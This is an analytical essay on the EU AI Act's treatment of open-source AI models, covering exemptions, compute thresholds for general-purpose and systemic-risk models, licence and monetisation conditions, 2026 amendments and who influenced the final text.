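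However, the proposal came close to exempting models that their developers only publish. Under the second recommendation, posting components in a public repository would not count as placing them on the market or putting them into service. A non-profit that ran a free chatbot would have had the baseline duties, and a company that sold access to a model would have had all of the duties. A developer who only uploaded a model for free would apparently have had none, however capable the model was, because the threshold applied only to models that someone put into service.

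### Should the act have covered open models?

Lawmakers were concerned about the companies that build on general-purpose models. In a note comparing the two drafts, the Council of the European Union said that both it and Parliament aimed to divide responsibilities more fairly along the chain from the model's maker to the final supplier. For example, a small firm that builds hiring software on an open model must manage the risks, but it did not choose the training data and may be unable to find out what the data contained. Parliament required documentation from model providers so that such companies could comply.

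The coalition's paper supports this concern. It explains that source code is usually enough to understand ordinary software, but understanding an AI system also requires knowing how its developers trained it. A language model therefore needs documentation from its original developer more than a timer library does. The coalition accepted this for models on the market or in service by including documentation in its baseline. But under its rule on repositories, the firm would have had to rely for documentation on the goodwill of a developer who had only uploaded a model.

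Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, the developer also cannot recall them, because other people can keep and change their copies. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it or switch it off for everyone. This is a reason to require checks before release, at least for models that could do serious harm.

EleutherAI and its partners replied that openness provides a check, because outsiders can study an open model without asking its maker. They cited Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into glamorous portraits and produced sexualised images of women. The app used Stable Diffusion, a model trained on a public LAION dataset, so a reporter could search the dataset and find images that encouraged this behaviour. If the model had been closed, she could have seen the bias but probably not found its source.

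The same case also shows the limits of outside scrutiny. The reporter found the cause after the app had reached the public, and her discovery could not change copies of the model that others had already downloaded. The coalition had described open foundation models as mainly research artifacts, intended for use only after further adaptation, yet a popular consumer app used this one. The reporter could also investigate only because the training data was public. The coalition wanted developers to disclose where their data came from and how they had processed it, but Parliament exempted AI components based on their licence, which a developer could grant without publishing any training data.

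## What did the final AI Act give open-source developers?

The final AI Act partly exempts open general-purpose AI models. Parliament had called these foundation models and given them no exemption. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the Act's four open-source provisions: Article 2(12) for AI systems, Article 25(4) for tools and components, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) for general-purpose models.

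### Systems and tools

Article 2(12) (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) exempts open-source AI systems from the act, with exceptions. The act still applies to systems supplied as high-risk, and to those covered by the bans in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. This is close to what GitHub proposed in October 2022.

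The exemption removes very little, because open-source systems must still follow the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency rules, which make up nearly everything the act requires of systems. It mostly frees open-source developers from a mild duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, and from some paperwork for systems in high-risk fields that the supplier considers harmless.

Article 25(4) does more for people who write components. A company that supplies a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical help they will give it. The article exempts anyone who offers tools or components to the public under an open licence, so a volunteer whose free library cleans data for a hiring program needs no such agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page shows that lawmakers wanted to encourage, but not require, such developers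 to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the article requires a developer who publishes one for free to reach a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, which is hard to imagine for a model with thousands of downloads. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

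### Duties for general-purpose models

To qualify for the exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use.

| Duty | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
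| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

*Recital 102* justifies waiving documentation on the grounds that a model with public weights and usage information is already highly transparent. The two remaining public duties concern what an open release may leave hidden. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and honour owners' refusals to allow data mining of their work.

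The act uses "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable models, and presumes that a model poses it if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Under Recital 104 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*), being open source is not a sufficient reason to exempt these models from the act's obligations. Publishing the weights can replace some paperwork, but it does not show that anyone has tested the model for serious dangers. The Commission's power to order a recall would also be of little use once the weights are public.

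A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced of its time. This could help an open project that passes the threshold years after the leading companies did. But the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the label.

### Three example models

The guidelines add a lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For many large language models, a developer can estimate the computation as

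C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). The six covers roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Likely status | Duties if the model qualifies as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Not general-purpose | None under Article 53 |
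| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose | Copyright policy, training summary, cooperation |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | All of them |

The smallest model is just below the threshold and would cross it if trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Even a much smaller model can cross it with enough training data. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but reaches 1.3 × 10^23 because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The threshold is also only an indication, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used. For the largest model, 3.6 × 10^25 is a minimum, because the provider must also count the compute used for work such as fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data.

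People who adapt someone else's model rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if their changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations for the 70-billion-parameter model. Even then, their duties cover only the changes.

The guidelines also settle the dispute over how to count EleutherAI's models. The European Commission treats different stages of a model's development as one model, so the 2,464 saved versions would count as 16 models. The final act dropped the registration duty that made this count matter.

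### Licences and money

A licence qualifies only if it lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require them to credit the author or share their own versions on the same terms. Licences that allow only research use, or that require extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users, do not qualify. Developers who release models under these licences must write the documentation, even though many of them describe the models as open.

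The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. This is hard to reconcile with its statement, a few paragraphs earlier, that the only conditions a licence should place on use are credit and sharing on the same terms. A developer who forbids weapons research would probably keep the exemption, but one who vaguely bans "harmful" uses might lose it.

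The developer must also not monetise the model. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page counts paid technical support and most uses of personal data as monetisation. But under the guidelines, paid support counts only if users are required to buy it or if the model will not work without it. A developer can sell optional support, or a premium version with advanced features, and keep the exemption for the free model. Charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free counts as monetisation, as does offering the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements.

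The guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital allows processing it to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, whereas the guidelines mention only security. A court could follow the recital on either point, because the guidelines are not binding.

### Does uploading a model count as placing it on the market?

Recital 103 protects less than Parliament's Recital 12b would have. Under Parliament's version, posting components on an open repository would not have counted as placing them on the market, so the act's product duties would not have applied to the uploader. Under the adopted recital, posting them should not "in itself" count as monetisation, which only keeps the uploader from losing the open-source exemptions. A developer with those exemptions can still be a provider that has to write a copyright policy.

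Parliament's protection for open-source developers was weaker than it looked because the binding Article 28b still covered open foundation models. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* called the combination of the protection and Article 28b ambiguous.

The guidelines list a general-purpose model's first upload to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. But the act's definitions require supply in the course of a commercial activity, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. The Commission also raised its threshold to 10^23 from the lower figure it first proposed, after deciding that research-only models from universities and nonprofits were not typical of what the act should cover. An academic group could therefore argue that its upload was not commercial, but the guidelines do not guarantee that this argument would succeed.

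Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face do not take on a provider's duties just by storing models, because a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository is the provider.

### What became of the five recommendations?

| The coalition's recommendation | Final act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Recital 103 describes the term, but no article defines it | Partly adopted |
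| Keep public repositories and joint development outside the act | Uploading is not in itself monetisation, but can be placing on the market | Mostly refused |
| Create an AI Office that works with open-source developers | The Commission has an AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models | Adopted in another form |
| Allow limited real-world tests under the research exemption | Article 2(8) leaves real-world testing out of the exemption | Refused |
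| Set proportionate duties for foundation models | Few duties for qualifying open models, and more above 10^25 operations | Largely adopted |

The act is more lenient on documentation than the coalition's own proposal. For qualifying open models without systemic risk, it waives the technical documentation and the instructions for companies that the coalition had included in its baseline. It also does not generally require their developers to reduce risks or check datasets for bias, as the baseline would have. A nonprofit that runs a free chatbot on its own open model therefore has fewer duties as a model provider than the coalition suggested. A developer who only uploads a model may have more, because the coalition would apparently have required nothing.

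This leniency disadvantages small companies that build on open models, because they do not get the right to documentation that Parliament had wanted for them. If their product is high-risk, Article 25(4) gives them part of that right.

The act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. The refusal to exempt real-world tests should do limited harm to the public demos the coalition had worried about, because Article 2(12) excludes open-source demos that are not high-risk from everything except the transparency duties.

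### Criticism of the exemptions

The French consultancy inno3 calls the exclusion of open AI systems "largely formal" because the copyright and training-summary duties remain. Those duties fall on providers of general-purpose models, so they do not affect someone who releases an open system built on another developer's model. Inno3's conclusion still seems right for open systems, because the exclusion in Article 2(12) has so many exceptions.

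Complaints about the Act's complexity are fairer. Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, described the treatment of open-source systems as an area of "confusion and concern", since it depends partly on how risky a system is. A developer may have to study the high-risk rules just to learn that they do not apply. The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, published in May 2026, may help (Mayer Brown, 2026). Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* presents the burden as manageable. It says most of the duties concern documentation, disclosure, copyright and privacy, and that many open-source developers already follow such practices. Hugging Face has some interest in presenting the work this way, since it offers tools for it.

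Models that are only partly open can also qualify for the act's exemption. A developer can keep the training data and code secret, yet Article 53 still waives documentation that would have described the training process and test results. The public summary of the training data fills some of this gap, but it would not have been enough for the reporter who investigated Lensa, who needed to search the dataset itself. Lawmakers had a reason not to require the full data, since that would have excluded developers who cannot legally republish what they trained on. But requiring only a summary weakens the claim that these models are transparent.

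*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish code and models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper may be liable under the act. This risk looks small for most open-source systems. It is more serious for a tool with a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, because the researchers may struggle to show that it exists solely for research once anyone can download it. They could still argue that publishing it was not a commercial activity.

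### Changes in 2026

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI left Articles 2(12), 53 and 54(6) and the two research exclusions unchanged. It changed Article 25(4), which now lists AI models among the things a supplier might provide, and made breaches of that paragraph punishable by fines. The exemption for open tools and components remains and still excludes general-purpose models. It is slightly less clear than before whether the exemption covers narrower open models, because the new list names models separately from components. Recital 103 counts models as components, so they should be covered.

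Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and open-source systems are not exempt. A developer can break the ban unintentionally if users can foreseeably produce such material without significant technical changes and the developer has not built in adequate safeguards. Developers of open image generators are at risk because users may be able to remove a filter. Under Recital 12 of the omnibus, which mentions open-source releases, corrective measures need only be reasonable for the way the developer released the system.

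Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source stewards from fines, but the AI Act has no equivalent role, so a nonprofit that publishes a model can be fined too. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines do not require them to retrain old models, and providers who no longer have information about the training data can explain this in their summary.

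In June 2026, GitHub, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla asked California to drop a rule in its AI Transparency Act that would make developers revoke open-source licences. They proposed the EU's transparency code as an alternative.

### Who influenced the final text?

The largest change between Parliament's draft and the final act was the partial exemption for open general-purpose models. It went in the direction the coalition wanted, but others were pushing the same way. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* welcomed Parliament's recitals on open components, warned that the binding text might stifle open models, and proposed its own amendments. Mistral AI, a French company that publishes open models, also lobbied for lighter rules. In November 2023, during the trilogue, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes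 of conduct instead. Their proposal failed, but as governments with votes in the Council, they had far more power over the compromise than any outside group.

Little in the wording suggests that the coalition deserves the main credit. Its paper left the threshold for stricter duties blank, so the figure of 10^25 did not come from there. Recital 103's test for monetisation closely follows the Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, including the technical support criterion that GitHub had tried to remove. The description of AI components is the clearest match with a specific request, but anyone reading Parliament's draft could have noticed that the term needed explaining.
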